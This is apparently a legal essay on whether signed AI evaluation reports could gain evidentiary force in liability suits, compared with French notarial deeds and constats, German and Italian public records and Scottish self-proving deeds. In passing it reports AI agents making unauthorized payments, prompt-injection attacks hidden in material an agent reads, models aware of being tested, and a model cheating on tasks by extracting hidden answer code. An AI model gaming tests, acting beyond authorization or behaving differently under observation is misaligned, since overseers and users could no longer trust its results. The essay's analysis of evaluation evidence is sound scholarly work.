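# Self-authenticating public records and the presumption of regularity as a model for admitting signed AI evaluation reports in liability disputes

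## What an AI evaluation report is and what a court would ask of it

A court usually wants the author of a document, a witness to its signing, or whoever keeps the files to vouch for it. Many legal systems drop that requirement for certain documents. Courts can admit a contract drawn up by a French or German notary, a properly witnessed Scottish deed, or a sealed American public record with little or no supporting testimony. For some of these documents, the judge must also accept the recorded facts until the other side disproves them. Judges also commonly start by assuming that public officials did their jobs properly, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity.

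AI developers now produce evaluation reports on the safety of their own products. In such a report, the developer or an outside tester states which tests it ran on an AI model and what the results were. If the model later causes a loss and someone sues, the developer will want the judge to read the report and believe it. Whether a court could treat a signed report somewhat like a notary's deed depends a good deal on what the report contains.

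### What the reports contain

Developers usually call their own reports system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, covers harmful requests, health advice, factual errors, deception of users, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. Much of it concerns how the model behaves as an agent, acting for its user by sending emails, editing files or spending money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, covers a similar range of topics and includes tests on biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

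A reader needs to know which model was tested, and the name on the report's cover does not always identify it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another of its reports. Outside testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell which model was answering them. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

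Several of OpenAI's tests bear on unwanted payments. In one, OpenAI tested Astra in realistic email, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, though every task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 6.8%, which fell to 4.3% when it had a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. In another, the security firm Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material that the agent would read, aiming at harms such as data theft and unauthorized payments. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. OpenAI also tested "dots", a line of always-on agents built on Astra, in 100 runs of 500 simulated emails each. In each run, 166 of the emails were attacks, including some attempts to divert payments. OpenAI scored none of the attacks as successful.

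A test's set-up can change the result substantially. OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 98.6% in another on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Developers also often test a model without the extra safeguards they apply in production. Anthropic did this in its agent tests of Opus 5.5, so the product a customer buys may behave better than the figures suggest.

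A grader, often another AI model, then marks the results. OpenAI had its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read Astra's written reasoning for signs that Astra was tailoring its behaviour to the grader. In two tests of how long-running work affects Astra's behaviour, the automated grader flagged a sample as a violation, and manual review found that it was a false alarm. Missed violations are harder to catch, because a bad payment that the grader passes is not flagged for review.

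The better reports include their own limits. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests of restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence either way. Developers who give such warnings do not always estimate the size of the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

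Outside testers depend heavily on the companies they test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer, and the other three were of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and computing credit. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

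These reports contain little that could count as a signature. OpenAI's card opens with a date and a change log. The title page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 carries the models' names, a date and the company's web address. METR writes that it "signed off" on its text about Mythos 5.2, meaning it approved the wording. A developer would probably have to add a signature before a court could presume anything from it.

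### The invoice case

In a hypothetical case, a firm lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and the agent pays a fraudulent one for £400,000. The firm sues the agent's developer. In its defence, the developer offers an evaluation report that it signed two months before release, in which it reported no payments to unverified accounts in 1,000 simulated tasks.

The two-month gap is realistic. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 9 November.

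The firm's lawyers might begin with authenticity. A document is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims and comes from the person named as its source. A forged report would fail this test, but a genuine one would pass even if it were full of mistakes, because authenticity does not imply that the contents are true. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence counts once the court considers it. A judge could admit the developer's report but give it almost no weight, perhaps because the simulated invoices looked nothing like the real one.

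Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers as proof of its truth. The report is hearsay if the developer uses it to prove that the agent passed 1,000 tasks. The people who ran the tests are not testifying, so the firm cannot ask them how they chose the tasks or handled awkward results. If the developer offers the report only to show what its managers had read before release, it is not hearsay, because the truth of its contents is not in issue.

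A presumption requires a court to treat one fact as shown once a party has shown another, until the opponent rebuts it. For example, many courts presume that a letter arrived (the presumed fact) if it was correctly addressed and posted (the base fact). The rebuttal standard is what the opponent must show, and how strongly, to defeat the presumption. A bare denial by the addressee might be enough in one court but not in another.

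A presumption can affect two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion is the risk of losing on that point if the court stays unconvinced. In an ordinary negligence claim, the firm already carries the burden of persuasion on the developer's carelessness. With a presumption in place, the firm's lawyers could no longer simply invite the judge to disbelieve the report. They would have to bring evidence against it and, depending on the legal system, might also have to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

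### Five questions about one report

A court that meant to rely on the developer's report for everything the developer wants from it would need answers to five questions:

1. Who issued the report?
2. Is it unaltered, and since when?
3. Did the testers run the tests as described?
4. Did they measure the results correctly?
5. Do the results show adequate safety or care in the disputed use?

It is tempting to slide down this list, and a signature makes the slide easier. But each answer needs its own evidence.

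Even the authorship of a report can be unclear. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and the agreed text appears in Anthropic's card as section 2.3.6, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Anthropic signed the whole card, the signature would identify who published that passage but not whose judgment it expresses.

Even if it is certain who issued a report, the text may have changed for honest reasons. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, rewriting parts of the alignment section, removing a chart and adding appendices. "The GPT-6 Astra System Card" can therefore refer to any of at least four genuine texts. In the invoice case, the court would need to know that it has the text the developer signed two months before release, not a version revised after the loss. Electronic signatures and timestamps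 can help establish this.

A seal cannot guard against a mistake in the original report. One of OpenAI's September revisions replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because the original runs were misconfigured. The published card carried the wrong scores for 19 days, and a seal on the 3 September text would have preserved those errors. Anthropic corrected smaller errors two days after publishing its June card. Some figures had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable", and the text named the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. These are ordinary errors, and the companies disclosed them, but a judge who presumed the tests were as described would have accepted errors of this kind.

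A test can also run exactly as described and still leave the measurement in doubt. METR (2026), for example, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. All three estimates came from the same runs, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. The developer in the invoice case has a smaller version of this problem. Its result of zero depends on what the grader treated as an "unverified account" and on whether a payment that the agent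 prepared but did not send counted as a payment.

The remaining step, from correct results to adequate safety or care, matters most to the firm. OpenAI's payment tests show how large that gap can be. The developer of an agent built on Astra could truthfully quote the zero from the simulated emails, although how much 1,000 clean tests can show is a separate statistical question. The firm could truthfully quote Gray Swan's 8.5%. Both figures can be correct because the attacks and set-ups were different, so the court would have to decide which test resembled the fraud. Experts can also reject a developer's inference after reading its whole case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. The review drew on some non-public material and found that Anthropic's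 report did not adequately support the conclusion.

### A weak and a strong form of the proposal

The idea of treating a signed evaluation report like a public record comes in two forms. In the weak form, the court accepts that the report is genuine. The base fact is a valid signature or seal, and the presumed fact is that the developer issued this text and that it has not been altered since signing. The developer then doesn't need to call a witness to prove a point the opposing firm may not dispute, and the firm can still challenge every figure in the report.

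In the strong form of the presumption, the court accepts the findings unless the firm disproves them. The base fact is that the report is genuine. Once that is established, the judge must accept that the developer ran the 1,000 tasks as described and that no payment went to an unverified account. This is practical because the engineers may have left, and calling witnesses to prove a thousand automated runs is slow and expensive. But the developer holds the test logs, the grader's instructions and the tested version of the model, so the firm would have to disprove the findings largely with material it does not have. Neither form covers adequate safety or care, so a court that treated a clean report as proof of reasonable conduct would be adding a further presumption.

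As of December 2026, no court, statute or scholar appears to have applied either form to AI evaluation reports, so the argument for doing so rests on analogy with other documents. Some testers would resist the comparison. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

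## Authentic instruments in civil-law countries

A French notary's deed has much of the legal force that the developer in the invoice case wants for its report. The judge must accept parts of the deed as true, and an opponent can dispute those parts only through a special and rather unpleasant procedure. Lawyers call such a document an authentic instrument in France, Germany, Italy and other civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on comprehensive codes. Notaries in these countries are trained lawyers who hold a public office. They draft contracts and advise both sides, while an American notary public mostly checks identities and witnesses signatures.

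### How a French deed gets its force

Under article 1369 of the French Civil Code, in the English version given by French Business Law, an authentic instrument must be "received" with the required formalities by a public official who has the legal power to act in the matter. Receiving it means, roughly, taking the parties' statements and recording them officially. Notaries of Europe's *Authentic Acts in Europe* lists notaries, judicial officers, courts, mayors and civil registrars among those who can do this, so a birth certificate and a mortgage deed can both be authentic instruments. The instrument can be electronic if the official makes and stores it as a government decree requires.

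The formalities are strict. The Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for civil cases, considered three loans that a couple had taken out by notarial deed, with an assistant notary representing them under a power of attorney. The notary should have attached the power of attorney to each deed, or stated in the deed that it was on file with his originals, but he did neither. The couple did not deny giving the power, and the bank argued that the omission had harmed nobody. The court still held that the deeds had lost their authentic status, and the bank lost the provisional mortgage it had registered based on them. Under Article 1370 (then numbered 1318), a defective deed still counts as an ordinary private document if the parties signed it.

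Under article 1371, a valid deed is proof of whatever the official states that he or she personally did or observed, until an opponent attacks it through a forgery procedure called *inscription de faux*. The Code of 1804 was worded more broadly, making a deed full proof of the agreement it contained (Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023). In *Preuve de la quittance d'une somme payée hors la comptabilité du notaire* (2019), the Paris notary Vignalou considers the modern text clearer and more accurate, because only the notary's own acts and observations have this special force as proof.

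The opponent starts the forgery procedure by filing a declaration at the court registry, in duplicate, with precise grounds for calling the deed false. A vague filing is inadmissible. The court informs the public prosecutor, and the judge may call in the official who drew up the deed. The judge then rules on the forgery, unless the deed is not needed to decide the case. An opponent who loses must pay a civil fine of up to €10,000 and possibly damages. French Business Law's *Article 303 of the French Code of civil procedure* and *Article 304 of the French Code of civil procedure* translate these rules. A claimant can also allege forgery in a separate lawsuit, and then has one month after the filing to serve the summons, according to French Business Law's *Article 314 of the French Code of civil procedure*.

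This procedure is so heavy because calling a notary's deed false comes close to accusing a public official of a serious crime. Under the Penal Code provision that Vignalou quotes, an official who forges a public document in the course of duty faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of €225,000. The procedure's own fine does not explain its weight, since someone who falsely denies having signed an ordinary private document faces the same maximum, as French Business Law's *Article 295 of the French Code of civil procedure* shows.

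### Observed facts and declared facts

The forgery procedure protects only some of a deed's contents, such as facts the notary records first-hand. Notaries of Europe gives the date, the place and the identity of the parties as examples of these facts. Statements that the parties made and the notary did not check get no extra force. If a seller declares before a notary that a house has no damp, the deed proves that the seller said so, and the buyer would need the forgery procedure to dispute that. But the buyer can use ordinary evidence to show that the house is damp.

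Vignalou discusses a family dispute that depended on this distinction. In 2002 a man divided some property among his three children, and one of them had to pay the other two a balancing sum. In the notarial deed, those two declared that they had received the money outside the notary's accounts. They later said that they had never been paid, and the third child eventually admitted it. The Cour de cassation held in 2019 that the receipt could be disproved without a forgery procedure, because the notary had heard the declaration but had not seen the payment. It nevertheless overturned the judgment that had favoured the two unpaid children, because the rules on evidence generally required a written document to contradict a written document, and an oral admission made out of court was not enough.

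So a declared fact can be hard to dislodge even without the special force, at least between people who signed the deed.

The notary's observations must also fall within the notary's role. The Cour de cassation held as early as 1898 that a notary's remark that a testator was of sound mind could be freely disputed. Assessing someone's mental state is not a notary's job, even when the notary has met the testator in person, as this one had.

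### Germany and Italy

German judges normally weigh evidence freely, but the European e-Justice Portal's *Taking of evidence* lists the rules on documents among the few exceptions. Under section 415 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO), a notary's properly made record of a declaration is full proof that the person made it. Bandel (2010), in *Sicherheit für Investoren*, explains that a judge's belief to the contrary then doesn't matter. Section 417 gives similar force to a public authority's record of its own decision. Section 418 covers other facts that an official certifies, such as the holding of a meeting and the resolutions it passed. It normally applies only if the official perceived the facts personally, according to the translation by the German Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, so the limit is much the same as in France. Under section 437, the court also presumes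 that a document is genuine if it looks official, and it can ask the supposed issuer if in doubt.

German law differs mainly in how an opponent can challenge a record. Sections 415 and 418 let the opponent prove the record wrong by ordinary means, such as a witness who was in the room, although the laws of a German state may restrict this for some certified facts. The opponent doesn't have to start a forgery procedure or risk a fine for losing one, but must still prove that the record is wrong, not just raise a doubt about it. The e-Justice Portal describes the usual German standard of proof as a practical degree of certainty that silences doubt without ruling it out entirely.

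Bandel, himself a notary, attributes the trust in notarial deeds to the office behind them. The presidents of the regional courts inspect notaries' work. A notary who breaches official duties can owe damages to the people affected and lose the office, and every notary must carry liability insurance. These are legal duties and do not depend on Bandel's opinion of his profession.

German law also gives some force to private documents. Under section 416, a signed private document is full proof that the signatory made the statements in it. If the firm in the invoice case did not dispute the developer's signature, the court would treat the report as genuine. If the firm disputed it, the developer would have to prove the signature was genuine, and the court would then presume that the text above it was too. This is close to the weak form of the proposal, but without a public official. Electronically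 signed documents have their own rules. The strong form would find less support in Germany. According to the e-Justice Portal, a report from an expert hired by one party can count as expert evidence only exceptionally, and only if both parties consent. A developer that paid an outside tester for a report could still submit it, but could not expect a German judge to treat the tester like a court-appointed expert.

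Italian law is closer to French law. Article 2699 of the Civil Code, reproduced in Regione Friuli Venezia Giulia's *Il Codice Civile Italiano*, requires a notary or other authorised official to draw up the document with the required formalities. Article 2700 makes the document full proof that the official issued it, that the parties made the declarations in it, and that the events the official attests to having carried out or witnessed took place. An opponent disputing any of this must bring a forgery action, the *querela di falso*. Full proof does not extend to the truth of the declarations, which the Court of Cassation left to the judge's own assessment in a 2018 ruling reported in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Atto pubblico* (2018).

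Italian courts have applied article 2700 to many documents besides contracts, including some that resemble test reports. Foroeuropeo's *2700. Efficacia dell'atto pubblico*, a collection of case summaries, includes a 2024 decision on inspection certificates from the state vehicle licensing office. The certificate is full proof of what the official directly checked on the vehicle, and only a forgery action can rebut that proof. A 2023 decision on medical certificates from public officials allowed the judge to assess the diagnosis freely. A 2022 decision on a road accident report required no forgery action to challenge the officers' impressions of how the accident had unfolded. All these officials were reporting at first hand, but the courts gave the strongest protection to the inspector's direct checks and withheld it where the official had to interpret or had only glimpsed a fast-moving event.

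Italian courts also recognise a middle level of protection. A 2020 decision reported in Foroeuropeo's *Verbale di immissione in possesso* concerned an official record of the handover of expropriated land. The opponent needed a forgery action to challenge facts that the official had personally observed. The court still considered the record inherently reliable where it described the official's investigation, but specific contrary evidence could undermine it. A general complaint that officials make mistakes was not enough.

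According to Foroeuropeo's summary of a 2021 decision, article 2700 covers only documents that public officials produce while exercising a public power to certify. A vehicle inspector works for the state, and the result of the inspection is very hard to contest. An AI developer might like to compare its product evaluations to these inspections, but neither its own safety team nor a private tester has a public power to certify.

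### Formality without a public officer

The developer could make its report look much more official, with numbered pages, a witness to the signature and a clause declaring the contents binding. The Danish bank Unibank tried something similar with its loan documents. Between 1990 and 1992 a Mr Christensen signed three acknowledgements of debt to the bank, totalling 830,000 Danish kroner. Each typed document bore the signature of a witness, apparently a bank employee, and stated that the bank could enforce it directly, as Danish law allowed. Christensen then moved to Germany, and Unibank tried to enforce the documents there under the Brussels Convention, a European treaty that made authentic instruments as easy to enforce across borders as judgments.

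The European Court of Justice rejected Unibank's argument in case C-260/97, *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), because documents between private parties "are not inherently authentic". A court in another country must be able to rely on an authentic instrument without investigating it, so a public authority must have established its authenticity. The judges also cited an official report on a parallel treaty, which required the authority to vouch for the content as well as the signature. The documents were enforceable in Denmark, but this did not change the result.

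*Unibank* concerns cross-border enforcement and does not determine how much weight a private document has as evidence, so a German court could still give Christensen's signature its ordinary effect under section 416. Under the ruling, however, formality alone does not make a document authentic. A report signed by the chief executive and witnessed by an employee would have about the same standing as Unibank's loan documents. The court also accepted authentication by any other authority that the state has empowered for the purpose, so a legislature could in principle give that power to a testing body.

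### The bailiff's record of a test

The French *constat* suits a test better than a notary's deed does. It is an official record of what a *commissaire de justice*, the successor to the bailiff or *huissier*, has observed in person. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, set out the rule in a 2016 opinion on *huissiers*. At the request of a court or a private person, the officer may make "purely material" findings, without any opinion on their factual or legal consequences. The findings stand in civil cases until someone proves the contrary, but in criminal cases they are only information.

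The same rule applies to today's commissaires de justice. Université Lyon 2's *Les missions du commissaire de justice* says that clients use them to document damage, noise or counterfeit goods and to confirm that a prize draw was run properly. Clients want an independent witness because these facts are fleeting or contested. An opponent can rebut the officer's report (constat) with ordinary contrary evidence, so its findings are less protected than a notary's first-hand observations, which must be challenged through the forgery procedure. This lower protection seems sensible, since the officer may be looking at unfamiliar machinery.

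Officers already use constats to record what software displays. Christophe (2017), a bailiff in Colmar, made one for the operator of the website petite-entreprise.net, which wanted proof of its audience in 2016 compared with 2015. Christophe first records what the client told him, that it runs the site and wants him to document its figures in Google Analytics, a tool that counts visitors. He then describes his own work, starting with the office computer he used. Such a record can prove which figures Google's tool displayed on that computer, but not that Google counted the visitors correctly. An officer at an AI evaluation would be in much the same position, because he would be watching a screen on which one program reports how another behaved.

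### Two documents for the invoice case

Suppose the developer's head of safety had gone to a French notary two months before release and declared that the agent made no payments to unverified accounts in 1,000 simulated tasks. The deed would prove who made the statement, on what date and in what words. The firm could deny those points only through the forgery procedure. Because the notary keeps the original, the court would also know that it was reading the text as it stood before the loss. A court could hardly get better answers to the first two of the five questions, who issued the report and whether anyone has altered it.

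The deed would not settle the third question, whether the tests ran as described, because the notary was told about 1,000 tasks but saw none of them. The firm could challenge the result with log files, an expert or a former employee. The written-evidence rule that defeated the two children in the family dispute should not prevent this, since the firm was not a party to the deed and a test run is an event rather than a legal transaction. German and Italian courts would also distinguish between whether the statement was made and whether it is true.

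Suppose the developer had hired a commissaire de justice to watch the run, which French law already allows. The officer could record the date, the computer, the model name and version shown on the screen, the instructions the engineers entered, and the totals that appeared at the end. The officer could also keep copies of the task files and logs. The court would then have an official record that a run took place and produced those totals. If the firm claimed that there had been no such run, or that the screen had shown three bad payments, it would have to produce evidence.

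The officer could record only the version name shown on the screen, and the firm might later have bought a different version. Someone with technical knowledge would have to connect the tested files with the deployed ones. An officer also cannot follow 1,000 automated tasks as they happen, and the Italian accident decision suggests that a court would be wary of anyone who claimed to have done so.

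How well a constat can answer the fourth question, whether the results were right, depends largely on what the officer does after the run. An officer who copies down the grader's total of zero has proved only what the grader displayed. But the officer could open the simulated bank's ledger and compare each account number with the developer's list of verified accounts. This is tedious, but it is still physical observation, so the officer could properly record that every payment went to an account on the list. The officer could also record that the agent had prepared two payments to other accounts without sending them, and leave the court to decide whether those count as failures. A constat has to leave out whether the list was sensible and the fifth question, whether the results show that the agent was safe enough to pay a real company's invoices, because both are matters of opinion.

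An officer sees only the run that the client has asked for. The developer could have run the tasks five times, changed the ones that the agent failed, and called in the officer for the sixth run. The resulting constat would be accurate but misleading about the agent. The developer could reduce this risk by fixing a large pool of tasks in advance and having the officer supervise a random draw from it, as officers already do for prize draws. The firm would then have little basis for complaining that the developer had picked the easiest 1,000 tasks from the pool. It could still object that no task in the pool resembled the fraud, and the constat would not address that objection.

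## Self-proving documents and registered deeds in Scotland

In Scotland a document can prove itself in court without a notary or any other public officer. Under the *Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995*, the person making a paper document signs it at the end, one witness signs afterwards, and the document gives the witness's name and address. The result is called a self-proving or probative document. An AI developer could do this with its evaluation report in five minutes, using an employee as the witness, since the Act does not disqualify employees. Unibank's witnessed loan documents had much the same form, but the bank could not enforce them in Germany. The form would give the developer some benefit in a Scottish court, though less than a notary's deed receives in a French one.

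### Valid documents and self-proving documents

Scots law separates the validity of a document from the proof of its signature. A few transactions, such as transfers of land, must be in writing, and a signature alone makes these documents formally valid. An unwitnessed contract to sell a house can therefore bind the seller, but if the seller denies having signed it, the buyer has to prove the signature. If the contract was witnessed, the court starts by presuming that the seller signed it.

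The Act grew out of the Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Requirements of Writing* (1988). The Commission objected that lawyers used "probative" both for documents signed with the correct formalities and for documents that only appeared to be, and it kept the word for the second meaning. It considered abolishing self-proving documents, or reserving the privilege for notaries, but decided that witnesses gave reasonable assurance without the expense of a notary every time. It expected people to use a witness for documents they might need to rely on years later, but not for letters that a final deed would soon replace. By that reasoning, a developer would use a witness for a safety report that it keeps in case of a lawsuit.

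An evaluation report is not one of the documents that must be in writing, so the rules on validity hardly affect it. The presumption in section 3 applies to paper documents more generally. But the section refers throughout to a "granter", which usually means someone who gives a right or takes on an obligation, and a developer who issues a report does neither. A court might first have to decide whether a developer can be the granter of a report.

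### What a court presumes under section 3

The court first checks that the document appears, on its face, to carry the granter's signature at the end and a witness's signature, with the witness's name and address, and that nothing in it suggests the signing or witnessing went wrong. The Scottish Law Commission had first proposed a longer list, including the witness's age and a statement that the witness saw the signing. The Law Society of Scotland thought some of this unnecessary, so the Commission cut the list to a minimum and left the challenger to prove any hidden defect. It still insisted that the face of the document should be enough at the start, because otherwise the rule would amount to "This document proves itself if certain extrinsic facts are proved."

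The court then presumes that the granter signed the document. If the document states when or where the granter signed, the court also presumes that the stated date or place is correct. (For wills, the court presumes this even if there was no witness.) The stated date would help the developer in the invoice case.

The presumption protects against tampering less than it appears to. Only wills need a signature on every sheet, while other documents need one only on the last page. The Commission was uneasy about this. It noted in 1988 that anyone with a word processor could replace an unsigned page without leaving a trace, and that logically such pages did not prove themselves. But a 1970 statute had already dropped the requirement to sign each page, businesses with bulky documents liked the change, and there was no evidence that forgery had increased, so the Commission concluded that "expediency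 wins". In a 300-page report, the page that matters to the firm might be page 140, and the court would presume that page genuine unless the firm proved that someone had swapped it.

### How a challenger removes the presumption

The firm could try to prove that the signature on the report is not genuine. It could also attack the witnessing. Under section 3(4), the court drops the presumption for the case in hand if the challenger establishes any of these facts:

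- The witness's signature is forged or is otherwise not the witness's own.
- The document also names the witness as a granter.
- The witness did not know the granter, was under 16, or was mentally incapable of acting as a witness.
- The witness neither saw the granter sign nor had the granter acknowledge the signature.
- The witness signed before the granter, or the two steps were not one continuous process.
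- The witness's name or address is wrong in some material way, or someone added it after the document had been registered or used in court.
- In a will of more than one sheet, one of the testator's signatures is not genuine.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. A witness "knows" the granter if the witness has credible information about who the granter is. The Commission wanted witnesses to see the signing, but Parliament also allowed the granter to acknowledge an earlier signature. Registers of Scotland, the public body that keeps the country's land and deeds registers, says in its guidance *Authentication of Registrable Deeds* that a granter could sign in August and acknowledge the signature in December, as long as the witness then signed immediately. It calls this legitimate but inadvisable.

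A document with a defect on the list may still be genuine. Suppose the developer's head of safety signed the report one evening and left it on a colleague's desk, and the colleague signed as witness the next morning without speaking to her. The head of safety's signature is genuine, but if the firm proves what happened, the presumption should, in the Commission's words, "fly off". The report is then in the same position as an unwitnessed one, and the developer has to prove the signature by ordinary evidence, which it could do simply by calling the head of safety.

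This is much less demanding than the French forgery procedure. The firm can look up the witness and ask what she saw, which is why the Commission wanted the witness's name and address on the document.

Section 4 lets the developer repair the defect. Anyone with an interest in a document can ask a court to certify that the granter signed it, or signed it on a particular date. The applicant normally proves this by affidavit, a sworn written statement, and can apply separately or during an existing lawsuit. If the court is satisfied, it has a certificate written on the document, and the certificate creates the same kind of presumption as a witness would have. The Commission meant this presumption to apply against everyone, and expected courts to demand the clearest proof if the circumstances were suspicious.

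### Company signatures and electronic documents

A director, the secretary or an authorised person can sign for a company in front of a witness. Two directors, a director and the secretary, or two authorised persons can also sign together without a witness. In both cases the court presumes that the company signed, but under Schedule 2 to the *Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995*, it does not presume that the people who signed were directors or had authority. By contrast, if someone signs as an officer of a local council or on behalf of a government minister, the court presumes that he or she was the right person to sign.

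The difference would rarely matter to a developer that relies on its own report, because it can confirm that its head of safety had authority to sign. It could matter if the firm used a less favourable report from the developer as evidence and the developer disowned it. The firm would then have to prove the signatory's authority, probably from the developer's files.

Developers publish their reports as electronic files, for which section 9C of the *Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995* has a parallel rule. The court presumes that the granter authenticated an electronic document if the document appears to have been authenticated by the granter, nothing in it suggests otherwise, and the signature is of the required type. Since April 2022 the *Electronic Documents (Scotland) Regulations 2014* have required a qualified electronic signature, the highest legal grade, which depends on a supervised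 certificate provider. No human witness is necessary. Section 9C itself contains no presumption about the date and, unlike the rule for paper, does not list facts that defeat the presumption of authentication.

The regulations also cover attachments, which could help a developer that wants to include its task files and logs. An attachment generally counts as part of an electronic document if the document refers to it and the attachment can be identified as the one meant. It does not need its own signature. If the law requires the main document to be in writing, the attachment must be in place before anyone signs. The law does not require an evaluation report to be in writing, so its logs could count as part of it even if the developer attached them after signing. A careful developer would still attach them first, because a careful opponent would ask when they were attached.

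### The Books of Council and Session

A self-proving document can go into the Books of Council and Session, a public register of deeds in Edinburgh. Most entries are wills, leases and agreements, according to Registers of Scotland's *Register of Deeds guidance*, and registration is usually voluntary. It costs £20, which includes one official copy, called an extract. *The Registers of Scotland (Digital Registration, etc.) Regulations 2022* opened the register to PDFs with a qualified electronic signature from October 2022.

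Registration for preservation is mainly for safe keeping. According to Registers of Scotland's staff manual, *Register of Deeds and Probative Writs*, the original goes to the National Records of Scotland permanently. Nobody can alter it after that, and only the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, can order its removal. The owner uses the extract instead. Under the *Writs Execution (Scotland) Act 1877*, an extract is equivalent to the registered original, except where someone challenges the original as a forgery.

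Registration for preservation and execution also lets a creditor enforce a debt without first suing, if the debtor agreed to this in the deed. The extract carries a warrant with the force of a court judgment. If the debtor does not pay after a formal demand, the creditor can enforce the debt against wages, money in a bank account or goods. A developer could promise in a registered contract to pay a customer a fixed sum after a fraudulent payment, and the customer might be able to use this route. The evaluation report contains no debt, so registering it for execution would achieve nothing.

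The staff check that a deed is an original in self-proving form, but they do not proof-read it or check that its contents are true. If the developer's report stated that the testers had run 1,000 simulated tasks when they had run only 100, the register would preserve the false figure permanently, and every extract would repeat it.

The developer might be unable to register the report, because Registers of Scotland refuses documents that appear to have no legal standing or effect in Scots law, even if they are self-proving or sworn before a notary. An evaluation report on its own creates no right or duty. The developer might have a better chance if it registered its contract with an outside tester and attached the report, although staff could still object.

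### Missing originals and actions for forgery

The forgery exception in the 1877 Act comes from an older body of law. Before the 1995 Act, a self-proving deed needed two witnesses. The old statutes did not specify the number, but lawyers inferred it from the general rule that one witness was not enough to prove a fact. A 1681 statute made it a crime to sign as a witness without knowing the granter and either seeing the granter sign or hearing the granter acknowledge the signature. The Commission could find no prosecutions and thought the real culprit was usually whoever had asked for the false witnessing.

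An opponent who believed a deed was false could bring an action of improbation, asking the court to declare it a forgery. An action of reduction asked the court to set a deed aside, for forgery or another reason. Pursuers (the Scottish term for claimants) often combined the two. Reduction is still available against a self-proving deed, but the challenger must bring enough evidence of, for example, fraud, forgery or coercion.

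The Court of Session's *William Wilson v Lord Saline*, decided in December 1704, shows how much weight an extract carried when nobody could find the original. Wilson was a creditor who had claimed some land belonging to Alexander Short. Lord Saline, Short's brother-in-law, said that Short had already transferred the land to him on 17 January 1662. The date was critical because Short was legally barred from disposing of his land from 20 January. Saline had an extract of the deed signed by the official who was in charge of the register in 1663, but a search found neither the original nor any entry in the register's books.

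Saline argued that he had handed the deed to a public office and should not suffer for its clerks' negligence or dishonesty. Wilson replied that if an extract were enough, a forger could register a false deed, take an extract, and bribe a clerk to remove the original before anyone compared the handwriting. The judges recalled that a Captain Waddel had his ear nailed to a public weighing beam for a similar fraud. He had paid to have a document showing that a debt was settled removed from the register, and then sued the debtor for the money again.

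The court found serious dangers on both sides. It ruled for Wilson, treating the missing deed as false, but limited the decision to the special facts and noted that Saline could still try to prove the deed's contents by other evidence. *Wilson* is therefore weak authority for a general rule, but one of Wilson's arguments applies quite well to AI evaluations. His lawyers said that an extract only reports another document, and that nobody should believe the report without seeing the original. The firm could make the same argument about an evaluation report if the developer had deleted the underlying logs.

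### Hearsay and business records

None of these rules makes the contents of the report presumptively true, but the developer does not need a presumption to put those contents before a Scottish judge. The *Civil Evidence (Scotland) Act 1988* abolished the rule against hearsay in civil cases, so a court can consider a person's out-of-court statement about anything on which that person could have given evidence directly. The Act also abolished the need for corroboration, so the judge could, but need not, accept the thousand clean tasks on the report alone. The firm can ask the judge to disbelieve the report without calling any evidence against it.

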